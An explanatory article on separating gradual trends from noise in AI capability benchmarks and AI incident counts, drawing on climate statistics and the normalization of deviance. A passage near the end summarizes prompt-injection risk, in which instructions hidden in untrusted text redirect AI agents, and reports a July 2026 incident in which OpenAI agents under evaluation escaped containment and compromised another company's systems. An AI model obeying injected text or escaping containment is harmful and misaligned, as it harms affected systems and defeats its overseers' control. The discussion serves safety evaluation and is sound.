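# Detecting Gradual Trends in AI Capabilities and Misuse Against Short-Term Noise

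## What counts as a trend, a change of trend and noise?

Trend detection means separating a lasting change in an indicator, which is a repeatedly recorded number, from the short-term movement around it. Climate scientists do this with ozone and temperature records, and people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) do it with scores for what AI systems can do and counts of the harm that AI does or helps people to do. An indicator's trend is its lasting direction and rate of change, and noise is short-term movement that reflects no lasting change in the thing measured. Noise can hide a slow change, and a chance run of high readings can look like one.

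The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, is a typical capability score. It combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number per model. The ECI gets a new data point only when a developer releases a model, and its highest score rises only when a new model beats every earlier one. A model that does this is a frontier model on this index. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. In 2026, by contrast, four models set new records between 5 February and 9 June.

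Misuse is instead counted by calendar period. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that collects AI incidents from the news, meaning events in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused harm or nearly did. Many are misuse, such as scams with cloned voices, and others are accidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a record 435 incidents for January 2026, against a six-month average of 326. That figure alone cannot show whether harm was rising or January was just a busy month.

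### Level, slope and noise

The simplest way to describe either indicator is as a sum:

reading = level + slope × time + noise

The level is the starting height and the slope is the rate of rise or fall, for example in points per year. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) applied this form to environmental records in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*. They grant that real change may never follow a straight line, but the line gives its approximate direction and size, which is enough for many practical purposes.

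An observer sees only the sum of trend and noise. Suppose an indicator gives five readings, 50, 53, 51, 56 and 57, and a single reading is typically about 3 points off the trend. Four different histories could have produced these invented numbers.

| What happened | Trend beneath the readings | Noise on top | Trend by the tenth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady slope of 2 points per reading | 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 | 0, +1, −3, 0, −1 | 68 |
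| One-off jump of 5 points after the third reading | 51, 51, 51, 56, 56 | −1, +2, 0, 0, +1 | 56 |
| Acceleration from 1 to 3 points per reading after the third | 50, 51, 52, 55, 58 | 0, +2, −1, +1, −1 | 73 |
| Nothing but noise | 53, 53, 53, 53, 53 | −3, 0, −2, +3, +4 | 53 |

All four histories fit the readings with a plausible amount of noise. The jump and the acceleration fit most closely, but this is weak evidence for them, because a history with an extra adjustable part can always fit some of the noise. By the tenth reading, the steady slope and the flat line are 15 points apart, five times the typical noise, while the steady slope and the acceleration are only 5 points apart.

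### A jump and an acceleration

The date at which a trend changes its slope or jumps to a new level is a breakpoint. Medical researchers, who often need to know whether a new policy changed an outcome, write the two kinds of change as separate terms. In the notation of *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, the equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε

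where T is the breakpoint, D is 0 before it and 1 from then on, and ε is the noise. The term β₂ is the jump, which lifts every later reading by the same amount. The term β₃ is the change in slope, and an acceleration is a positive β₃. The slope ratio, (β₁ + β₃)/β₁, compares the new slope with the old.

A jump and an acceleration can happen at once. "Reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setters among them, with a slope of 14 ECI points a year, and another to the record-setters among other models, with a slope of 6, so the slope ratio is about 2.3. The lines are nearly 5 points apart at the breakpoint, which is the jump. The steeper slope adds about 8 more points each year, so it contributed as much as the jump within about seven months, and its contribution keeps growing. A forecaster who mistakes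 a jump for an acceleration will overshoot by more every year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

Whether a rise counts as an acceleration also depends on the scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, reached at equal intervals, curve upward on an ordinary chart but form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The slope of that line depends on the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year at a steady rate, and growth on this scale would accelerate only if the doubling time fell, say to three months.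 For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms of time horizons before looking for a breakpoint.

### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and quadrupling the number of tasks halves the typical error. A model that can solve half of all tasks of some type will usually score between 40% and 60% on a random set of 100, and between 45% and 55% on a random set of 400.

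Models also generate text partly at random, so a second run of the same test can give a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at the setting that should in theory remove randomness. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run may therefore be luck. Scores on small tests tend to vary most. *Jais 3* (2026) tested the Arabic-centred model of the same name three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The widest variation, a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of up to 4.2 points, came on a test of 100 questions.

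Averaging over repeated runs shrinks this variation, but it does little about a shortage of tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the two errors with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs per problem. Their formula is

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ R) ÷ N

for N tasks and R runs of each. Raising R shrinks only the second term, and here that term was small, because the models passed about 80% of the problems on all five attempts or failed them on all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the uncertainty range by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. With the error computed properly, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. These figures hold for one benchmark at one randomness setting. The error from the choice of tasks also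 matters less to a reader who cares only about those 99 problems, and returns in full for anyone who wants to know about programming in general.

Some errors remain no matter how many tasks or runs a test includes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with uncapped computing resources than under strict limits. Repeating the test on the same machines would repeat the error. If a tester changes machines between models, the resulting difference in scores appears in the record as a jump in capability.

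The timing of model releases also adds noise. If no new frontier model comes out for a year, the capability record can't be used to tell when in that year the slope changed, even after later releases. When developers release more often, record-setting models cluster together and progress can look faster than it is. Epoch AI checks for this by drawing a line between successive records and comparing daily values along it, so that months with many releases get no extra weight.

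Incident counts fluctuate even if nothing about AI changes. When events happen independently of one another, a monthly count varies by roughly the square root of its average, so a month that averages 326 would typically land within 18 of it. January's 435 is six times that far above the average, too far to be explained by this kind of chance alone. But news coverage comes in bursts, and one scandal or election can prompt many stories. The AI Incident Database, a public archive whose human editors vet each case, added 148 records from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the three months before. According to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, the larger batch came partly from a deliberate search of Kosovo's local press, and at least 15 of the new records concern Kosovo.

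A change like this in attention, rules, detection or record-keeping is a reporting effect. More months of data do not remove it, and a lasting one can produce a slope by itself. The direction of a trend can also depend on the measure. For example, the OECD notes that AI incidents have recently drawn more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

Records also arrive late. One of the 148 was an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland dated June 2021. Stanford HAI warns that the archive's yearly totals, 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, keep changing as editors add old cases. The newest months are therefore the least complete, and an apparent slowdown at the end of a record may disappear a year later. Waiting removes most of this error but delays the answer.

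### Confidence, power and the price of an early alarm

A confidence interval shows how far noise may have thrown off an estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a 95% confidence interval as a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The best straight line through the five invented readings rises by 1.7 points per reading. With noise of 3 points, the 95% interval for this slope runs from about −0.2 to 3.6. It includes zero, so these five readings cannot rule out a flat trend.

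Failing to rule out a flat trend is weak evidence that the trend is flat. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Suppose the invented indicator truly rises by 2 points per reading, and the test detects a trend only when the estimated slope is at least twice its typical error. Power is then about 54% with five readings and almost 100% with ten. Weatherhead and colleagues plan for a power of 90%.

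These calculations assume that the error in each reading is independent of the others. Often the errors are autocorrelated, meaning that successive readings tend to err in the same direction. A warm day tends to follow a warm day, and a month of heavy press interest in AI may well follow another. Such stretches resemble trends, and they make a record less informative than the same number of independent readings would be. Weatherhead and colleagues show that when the correlation between one month's noise and the next is 0.5, the uncertainty of the slope is about 1.7 times what it would be for equally large but independent noise.

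Someone who watches the data as they arrive has to choose when to act. A false alarm signals a change when nothing lasting has changed, and detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm it sets off. Suppose a monthly count has independent noise of 10 and averaged 100 over its baseline, the past period the monitor compares new readings with. The monitor raises an alarm in any month when the count is above a fixed threshold. At some point the true average rises to 115 and stays there.

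| Alarm threshold | False alarms before the rise | Average wait for an alarm after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | one every 6 months | 1.4 months |
| 120 | one every 44 months | 3.2 months |
| 130 | one every 62 years | 15 months |

A low threshold detects the rise quickly because most months at the new average exceed it, but many months at the old average exceed it too. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Less noise improves both. If the noise were 5 instead of 10, a threshold of 115 would still give one false alarm every 62 years, and the average wait to detect the rise would fall from 15 months to two.

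## Why do people miss slow change in a noisy record?

Most people who follow an indicator set no alarm threshold. They judge the latest reading against their memory of earlier ones, which is a poor baseline. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the term "creeping normalcy" for this problem in his book *Collapse* (2005). In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the lecture behind one of the book's chapters, he borrows the term from politicians and applies it to a slow trend hidden by wide fluctuations.

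His main example is global warming. If every summer were 0.17 degrees warmer than the last, people would soon notice. But one summer may be three degrees warmer than the one before it, and another four degrees cooler. Suppose the trend is 0.17 degrees a year (the world has warmed more slowly than that) and a typical summer is 2 degrees above or below it. A given summer would then be warmer than the one before it only 52% of the time. Of two summers thirty years apart, the later would be warmer 96% of the time.

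Diamond also describes a mechanism that does not depend on noise. Because each year is only slightly worse than the year before, people's idea of normal shifts with the trend, and decades may pass before somebody realises that conditions used to be much better. Averaging over many years would remove the noise, but it would not help a person whose idea of a normal year had already shifted.

### Two related ideas

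The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar drift in 1995, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. In his account, each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and measures losses from there, so the standard drops when one generation replaces another, even if no individual's standard changes. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports a case from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. There, 73% of the older fishermen who haul nets in from the beach recognised one species of shark as overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. Older fishermen may remember fish as more plentiful than they were, so such interviews are better evidence that the baselines differ than of how far the shark has declined.

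The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for cases in which people see warning signs and reclassify them. She introduced it in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after the rubber O-rings that sealed a booster rocket failed. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes examining NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, with access to over 122,000 pages of the agency's documents. She had expected to find that managers broke rules, but they had followed them.

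Engineers repeatedly found O-ring damage after a flight, recorded it as a sign of possible danger, analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. The first of these decisions set a numerical standard for tolerable damage, and the successful flight that followed made it a precedent. The signs were also hard to interpret at the time. Several clean flights might follow a repair, or the damage might have a cause that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage was frequent it became routine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, with Vaughan as a member, reached findings similar to those on *Challenger*.

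The remedy depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. If noise hides a trend, a longer record helps. If generations start from different baselines, the record has to reach back before anyone's career began. Neither remedy would have helped NASA, which had the records and studied them but lacked a standard that could not be relaxed after a successful flight.

### How fast the sense of normal moves

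Diamond's decades are the time people take to notice a change, but their standard for what is normal can shift much faster. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimate that this shift takes about five years. They collected 2.18 billion location-tagged posts by Twitter users in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and picked out those that mentioned the weather. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature of 1981–1990 as the reference.

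People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold at cold times of year or unusually hot in hot, humid places. The effect wore off with repetition, and in counties where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

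People might have stopped commenting on unusual temperatures because they had adapted, with better heating or warmer coats. To check this, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still worsened the mood of these posts after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on them, so people had come to expect the temperatures but were still uncomfortable in them.

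If temperature rises by *s* degrees a year and people judge each year against the weather of *L* years earlier, every year seems *s* × *L* degrees warmer than normal, however long the rise continues. At 0.05 °C a year and a lag of four years, the apparent excess is 0.2 °C in both the first decade and the tenth. It grows only if warming speeds up. A person who judges this way can notice an acceleration but will never see how far a steady trend has gone, and an automatic monitor with a rolling baseline has the same weakness. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions century, 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected by then.

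The measure is limited because posts record what people find worth mentioning, which may differ from what they believe about the climate, and because the estimates for humid heat are less precise than those for cold. Moore and colleagues also note that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than ordinary temperatures. If the same holds for AI, people would stop remarking on a steady flow of cloned-voice scams well before they stopped remarking on a spectacular attack.

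### Reacting too little and too much

Moore and colleagues call their finding a "boiling frog" effect, after the frog that supposedly sits in slowly heated water until it dies. They concede that the story is apocryphal, and real frogs do leave the water as it warms. Experiments show that people sometimes see too much change as well as too little, though the story suggests only the second error.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, asked students to watch coloured balls that a computer drew from an urn holding mostly red ones. Before each draw the computer might switch, once and for good, to an urn holding mostly blue ones. The students had to work out whether it had switched. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the right answer. After a blue ball,

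odds of a switch = d × (p + (1 − p)q) ÷ ((1 − p)(1 − q))

where *p* is the probability that the switch had already happened at the previous draw, *q* is the chance of a switch before each draw, and *d* is how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red. After a red ball, the formula divides by *d* instead of multiplying.

The same observation can therefore imply very different probabilities of a switch. Suppose the first ball is blue. If switches are rare (*q* = 2%) and the urns are similar (*d* = 1.5), the probability that a switch has occurred is 3%. If switches are common (*q* = 20%) and the urns are very different (*d* = 9), it is 69%.

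The students could see *q* and the contents of both urns throughout, but they still responded mainly to the balls. In one experiment, 40 of them stated a probability after each draw. In the noisiest and most stable setting, a blue ball typically raised their estimate by 2 percentage points instead of the 6 given by the formula. In the clearest and least stable setting, it raised their estimate by 12 points instead of 23. They were too cautious in 11 of the 12 settings, and by the most where change was likely and the evidence was good.

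When another 50 students instead bet on the colour of the next ball, the overall tendency reversed, and they changed their bets 42% more often than an ideal player would. An ideal player first bets on blue when a switch becomes more likely than not. On average, the students waited until the probability of a switch was 90% in the clearest and least stable setting, but only 11% in the noisiest and most stable one. So the task affects whether people react too much or too little overall, but in both experiments they came closest to over-reacting where the signals were poor and change was rare.

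This can be reconciled with Diamond. Someone who takes each reading at face value will worry after a high month and relax after a low one, and can miss the gradual trend. The experiments do not test that directly, since the urns switched abruptly and the students knew the odds. An analyst of AI misuse knows neither how often the trend changes nor how noisy the reports are. Massey and Wu also offer two business cases, though they caution against relying on such stories. In the late 1980s Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making chips that never displaced the old one. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn, which later went bankrupt, had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad.

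How a record is presented also changes how people react to it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people the history of a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw only whether the lake froze each winter. The trends in the two graphs were equally strong. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5, while those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations and reappeared in a replication and in a test with real lakes. The study came out in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

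A yes-or-no record makes people take a slow trend more seriously partly by making it look like a sudden jump. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the record of whether a lake froze each winter reported a sudden shift, against 56% of those who saw temperatures, although both records changed at a constant rate. A computer model that used Bayes' rule to search for sudden shifts had the same tendency. It could attribute a gradual rise in temperature to ordinary variation between winters, but it tended to treat a run of unfrozen winters as a sudden shift. The experiment probably overstates how often people see shifts that are not there, because it defined a shift as any pronounced deviation from the typical pattern, and one unusual winter could meet that definition. A forecaster who mistook a steady trend for a jump would expect the wrong future.

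Exponential growth causes a separate error, even in a record without noise. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who extend an exponentially growing series by eye usually guess far too low. Suppose a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two in four months. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict 7 hours two years after the start, but if the horizon keeps doubling, it will be 64 hours.

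### Comparing each AI model with the last

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI safety assessments rely too much on comparing each new model with its predecessor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed and called the improvement modest, but added that "the frog continues to boil," an image of gradual danger that goes unnoticed.

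The increase from 8.4 to 15 days is a factor of 1.8. Two readings cannot establish a trend, and graders' estimates are rough. But if the figure increased by the same factor with each of the next three models, it would reach about 85 days, ten times the level of Opus 5.5, and each model would look like a modest improvement on the one before. A reviewer who asks only whether the latest step is alarming could approve all of them.

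Noise weakens this kind of comparison further. Suppose each model truly scores 2 points more than the last, each score has a typical error of 3 points, and a tester accepts a gain as real only if it is at least twice the typical error of the difference between the two scores. The tester will detect a model's gain over its predecessor about 6% of the time, and its gain over the model ten releases back more than 99% of the time. The near-ties that Zhou and colleagues found between neighbouring models suggest that such small steps are common. People who compare only neighbours will often see no progress, which is one source of mistaken claims that AI has reached a plateau. Retesting older models on the same tasks and machines is the obvious remedy, but it costs money and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model.

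A threshold fixed in advance would also help if it named a number on the test in question. Mowshowitz complains that nobody has said what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold in this case, and he describes the final judgement as "vibes", although he thinks it usually turns out right. A threshold also gives outsiders little to follow before models cross it. The lake in Liu and colleagues' experiments froze in some winters and not in others, so its yes-or-no record changed between winters. If models cross a threshold only once, the record will stay at "not crossed" for release after release, however close they come.

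Mowshowitz worries more about a sudden jump. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he doubts the current method would give advance warning. Test scores could then rise smoothly while the danger rose all at once, and even a perfect reading of the trend in scores would not predict when that would happen.

### An uneventful record as evidence of safety

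*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applies Vaughan's idea to companies that let language models take consequential actions based on text they cannot trust. An attacker can hide instructions in such text (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so teams drop a human check as a temporary shortcut, and the shortcut becomes the new baseline. Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will care before prompt injection causes serious economic harm. Rehberger's examples of risky products make the drift plausible, but he does not measure how much checking companies did before and after, so the size of the change is unknown.

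Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Each model generation a company deploys without catastrophe loosens its implicit safety baseline for the next. Commercial competition adds pressure to release models, safety findings may not reach decision-makers, and the companies largely write and enforce their own rules.

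A run of successes is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. But that evidence can be weak. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 1-in-5 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 0.5%. With a 1-in-20 risk, it would have been 29%. The record was therefore strong evidence against a 1-in-5 risk but not against a 1-in-20 risk, which would still have been unacceptable. A clean record is even weaker evidence about a new AI model, because the new model is a different system from the one that ran without incident. This supports Barkett and colleagues' recommendation that each more capable generation should need its own safety evidence.

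It is unclear whether AI companies have drifted. Barkett and colleagues base their case on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. All ended badly, so they illustrate how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues also admit that the evidence from AI companies, such as revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers, fits equally well with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

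They propose distinguishing learning from the normalization of deviance by coding successive versions of the companies' safety policies and comparing the dates of the changes with outside events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and tend to qualify or strengthen the thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive. Such a study could start with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems, since it provided new safety information on a known date.

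## How long must a record be before a trend shows through the noise?

An analyst can use a simple calculation to estimate the trend in a finished record and how far off that estimate may be. The same calculation can be rearranged to find how long a record must be to detect a trend of a given size. For AI incident counts, this is often several years.

### Fitting a line

The standard method is least-squares regression, which picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the readings and the line as small as possible. The slope of that line is

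slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is a reading, t is its date, and a bar marks an average. The estimate has a standard error, which is its typical distance from the true slope. If the errors in the readings are independent and typically of size σ,

standard error = σ ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

For five readings at equal intervals, the sum under the root is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so noise of 3 points gives a standard error of 0.95 points per reading. With ten readings, the sum is 82.5 and the standard error falls to 0.33, about a third as large.

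The error falls this fast because a longer record has more readings and spreads them over a wider span. Doubling the readings alone would shrink the error by a factor of √2, as in any average. Doubling the span shrinks it by a further factor of 2, because the same change in slope moves the ends of the line further. Together they shrink the error by a factor of 2 × √2, or 2 to the power 3/2, so a record four times as long has an eighth of the error. Weekly readings in place of monthly ones add no span, and closely spaced readings tend to share their errors, so collecting data more often is a poor substitute for a longer record.

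### The rule for monthly data

With monthly readings over n years, and dates measured in years, the sum under the root is almost exactly n³. If φ is the autocorrelation from one month to the next,

standard error of the yearly slope ≈ σ × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) ÷ n^(3/2)

Weatherhead and colleagues accept a trend as real when the estimated slope is more than twice its standard error, which happens by chance about 5% of the time when there is no trend. If the true slope were exactly two standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall short of that bar. To clear it 90% of the time, the true slope must be about 1.3 standard errors higher, or 3.3 in all. Setting the slope equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives their rule:

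years needed = [3.3 × (σ ÷ yearly slope) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

An analyst with a hypothetical monthly count of AI incidents would take its natural logarithm, as with time horizons, so that steady growth forms a straight line. Suppose φ is 0.3 and the noise is also 0.3 on the log scale, which puts a typical month about 35% above trend or 26% below it. Growth of 20% a year is a slope of 0.182. The bracket is then 3.3 × 1.65 × 1.36 = 7.4, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives a required record of 3.8 years.

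| Growth per year | Noise (log scale) | φ | Years needed | Monthly count by then, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 times |

Incidents would have doubled by the time the test was likely to detect 20% growth. Either halving the noise or doubling the slope shortens the wait by 37%.

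The rule needs a value for φ, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Weatherhead and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the analyst estimated the φ of 0.3 from only two years of monthly counts, the 3.8 years could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.5 years.

A change in how the data are collected also lengthens the record needed. If a database adopts new rules halfway through the record and their effect on the count is unknown, the analyst has to estimate the jump along with the slope. This doubles the standard error of the slope and makes the required record about 1.6 times as long, or 6 years in the example. Ignoring the jump is worse because it can create a false trend. If new rules raise the count by 20% halfway through a flat four-year record, the count will appear to grow by 7% a year. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend running the old and new instruments side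 by side for a while to measure the jump. An incident database could do the same by classifying several months of events under both sets of rules.

The rule can also help in choosing what to monitor. The best indicator is the one with the largest expected trend relative to its noise, which may not be the steadiest one. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that measure ultraviolet radiation. A rise of 5% per decade would take 17 years to detect in Tallahassee, where the record is quieter, and 20 years in Detroit. But they expected ozone loss to cause a larger rise in Detroit, so the expected trend would take 26 years to detect there and 33 years in Tallahassee.

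### Why a change of slope takes longer

Suppose the invented count's growth speeds up halfway through the record, from 20% to 44% a year, which doubles the slope on the log scale. To detect the change, the analyst has to compare two slopes, each estimated from half the record. Halving the length makes each slope's error 2.8 times as large, and subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by a further 1.4. The difference therefore has four times the error of a single slope fitted to the whole record. To make up for this, the record has to be 2.5 times as long, or 9.6 years instead of 3.8, with 4.8 of them after the change.

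A long earlier record helps only up to a point. Even an analyst who knew the old slope exactly would need 3.8 years of new data if the level might have jumped when the slope changed. These figures also assume that the analyst knows when the change happened. Noise will nearly always make the slope seem to change at some date, so tests for an unknown breakpoint require stronger evidence.

Climate scientists have faced this problem with global temperature, whose record is far longer than any for AI. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature series ending in 2023 and detected no change in the rate of warming after the 1970s. In one series, the best-fitting lines rose by 0.019 °C a year from 1970 to 2012 and by 0.029 °C a year from 2013 on, 53% faster. The second rate would have had to reach 0.039 °C a year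 for the change to be detectable. They calculated that if warming sped up in 2010, the rate must have risen by at least 84% for the change to be detectable in 2024, but a rise of 58% would be enough by 2030 and 39% by 2040.

Reducing the noise gave an answer sooner. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, first subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, then found a statistically significant increase in the warming rate. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the subtraction is imperfect and the tests don't account for its uncertainty. An analyst of AI incidents could likewise remove records that came from a one-off search, such as the AI Incident Database's search of Kosovo's press. But an adjustment chosen after looking at the data can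 remove a real trend or create a false one.

### A test that uses only the order of the readings

Regression squares the distances between the readings and the line, so one extreme month can pull the line a long way. The Mann-Kendall test avoids this by checking only whether later readings tend to be higher than earlier ones. A short record can be tested by hand. The table below uses six invented monthly counts: 20, 24, 22, 29, 27 and 31. Each cell gives the slope between two of them, which is the later count minus the earlier one, divided by the number of months between them.

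| Earlier count | to 24 | to 22 | to 29 | to 27 | to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4 | +1 | +3 | +1.75 | +2.2 |
| 24 | | −2 | +2.5 | +1 | +1.75 |
| 22 | | | +7 | +2.5 | +3 |
| 29 | | | | −2 | +1 |
| 27 | | | | | +4 |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs rise and two fall. The test statistic S is the difference, 13 − 2 = 11. If there were no trend, every order of the six numbers would be equally likely. Of the 720 possible orders, 20 give an S of 11 or more and 20 give −11 or less, so a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

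The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's guide *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend* recommends looking up exact probabilities for records of up to ten readings. For longer records, the analyst calculates the variance of the test statistic S, which is n(n − 1)(2n + 5) ÷ 18 for n readings if no two are equal. The analyst then moves S one closer to zero and divides it by the square root of the variance. A result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as a trend.

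Sen's slope, which is usually reported with the test, is the median of all the pairwise slopes. Here the median of the 15 slopes is 2.2 incidents a month, close to the regression slope of 2.0. The two estimates would be further apart if a scandal pushed the last count from 31 to 60.

| Last count | Regression slope | Chance of such a result without a trend (regression) | Sen's slope | Chance of such a result without a trend (Mann-Kendall) |
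|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2.0 | 1.5% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 6.2 | 7.0% | 3.0 | 5.6% |

The extreme month triples the regression slope but weakens the evidence for a trend, because the other readings now lie far from the line. Sen's slope rises by about a third. S stays at 11 because 60, like the 31 it replaced, is higher than the other five counts.

The first row shows that regression makes better use of the data than the rank test when the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. *Branch of Systems Analysis Technical Memorandum 91.1* (1991), by hydrologists at the US Geological Survey, reports simulations with records of 6 and 36 readings in which a small share of the readings came from a second distribution with a higher mean and three times the spread. Rank methods had a modest advantage, even though the departure from normality was too slight for an analyst to notice. Rank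 methods are therefore a sensible default for incident counts, where extreme months are common. For benchmark scores on a large number of tasks, the errors are closer to normal and regression should do at least as well.

Seasonal cycles also add noise. *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data* (Hirsch, Slack and Smith) adapted the test for records with a yearly cycle by comparing each month only with the same month in other years. Like the original, this version assumes that successive readings are independent. *A nonparametric trend test for seasonal data with serial dependence* (Hirsch and Slack, 1984) corrected it for autocorrelation. In simulations, the corrected test controlled false alarms except when the autocorrelation was strong and long-lasting or the record was only about five years long, and most AI records are no longer than that.

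### False alarms from the wrong model of noise

An analyst who underestimates the noise will find trends that do not exist. If the true standard error of the slope is k times the assumed one, a flat record will pass the two-standard-error test whenever noise alone moves the estimated slope more than 2/k true standard errors from zero. The table gives approximate results for a long, flat monthly count.

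| What the analyst ignores | k | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.3 | 1.4 | 14% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 1.7 | 25% |
| Variance four times what the model assumes | 2 | 32% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.3 and variance four times what the model assumes | 2.7 | 46% |

A record with positive autocorrelation contains less information than the same number of independent readings. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) gives a formula for long records, in which L readings are equivalent to about L × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ at 0.3, four years of monthly counts are equivalent to about 26 independent readings instead of 48.

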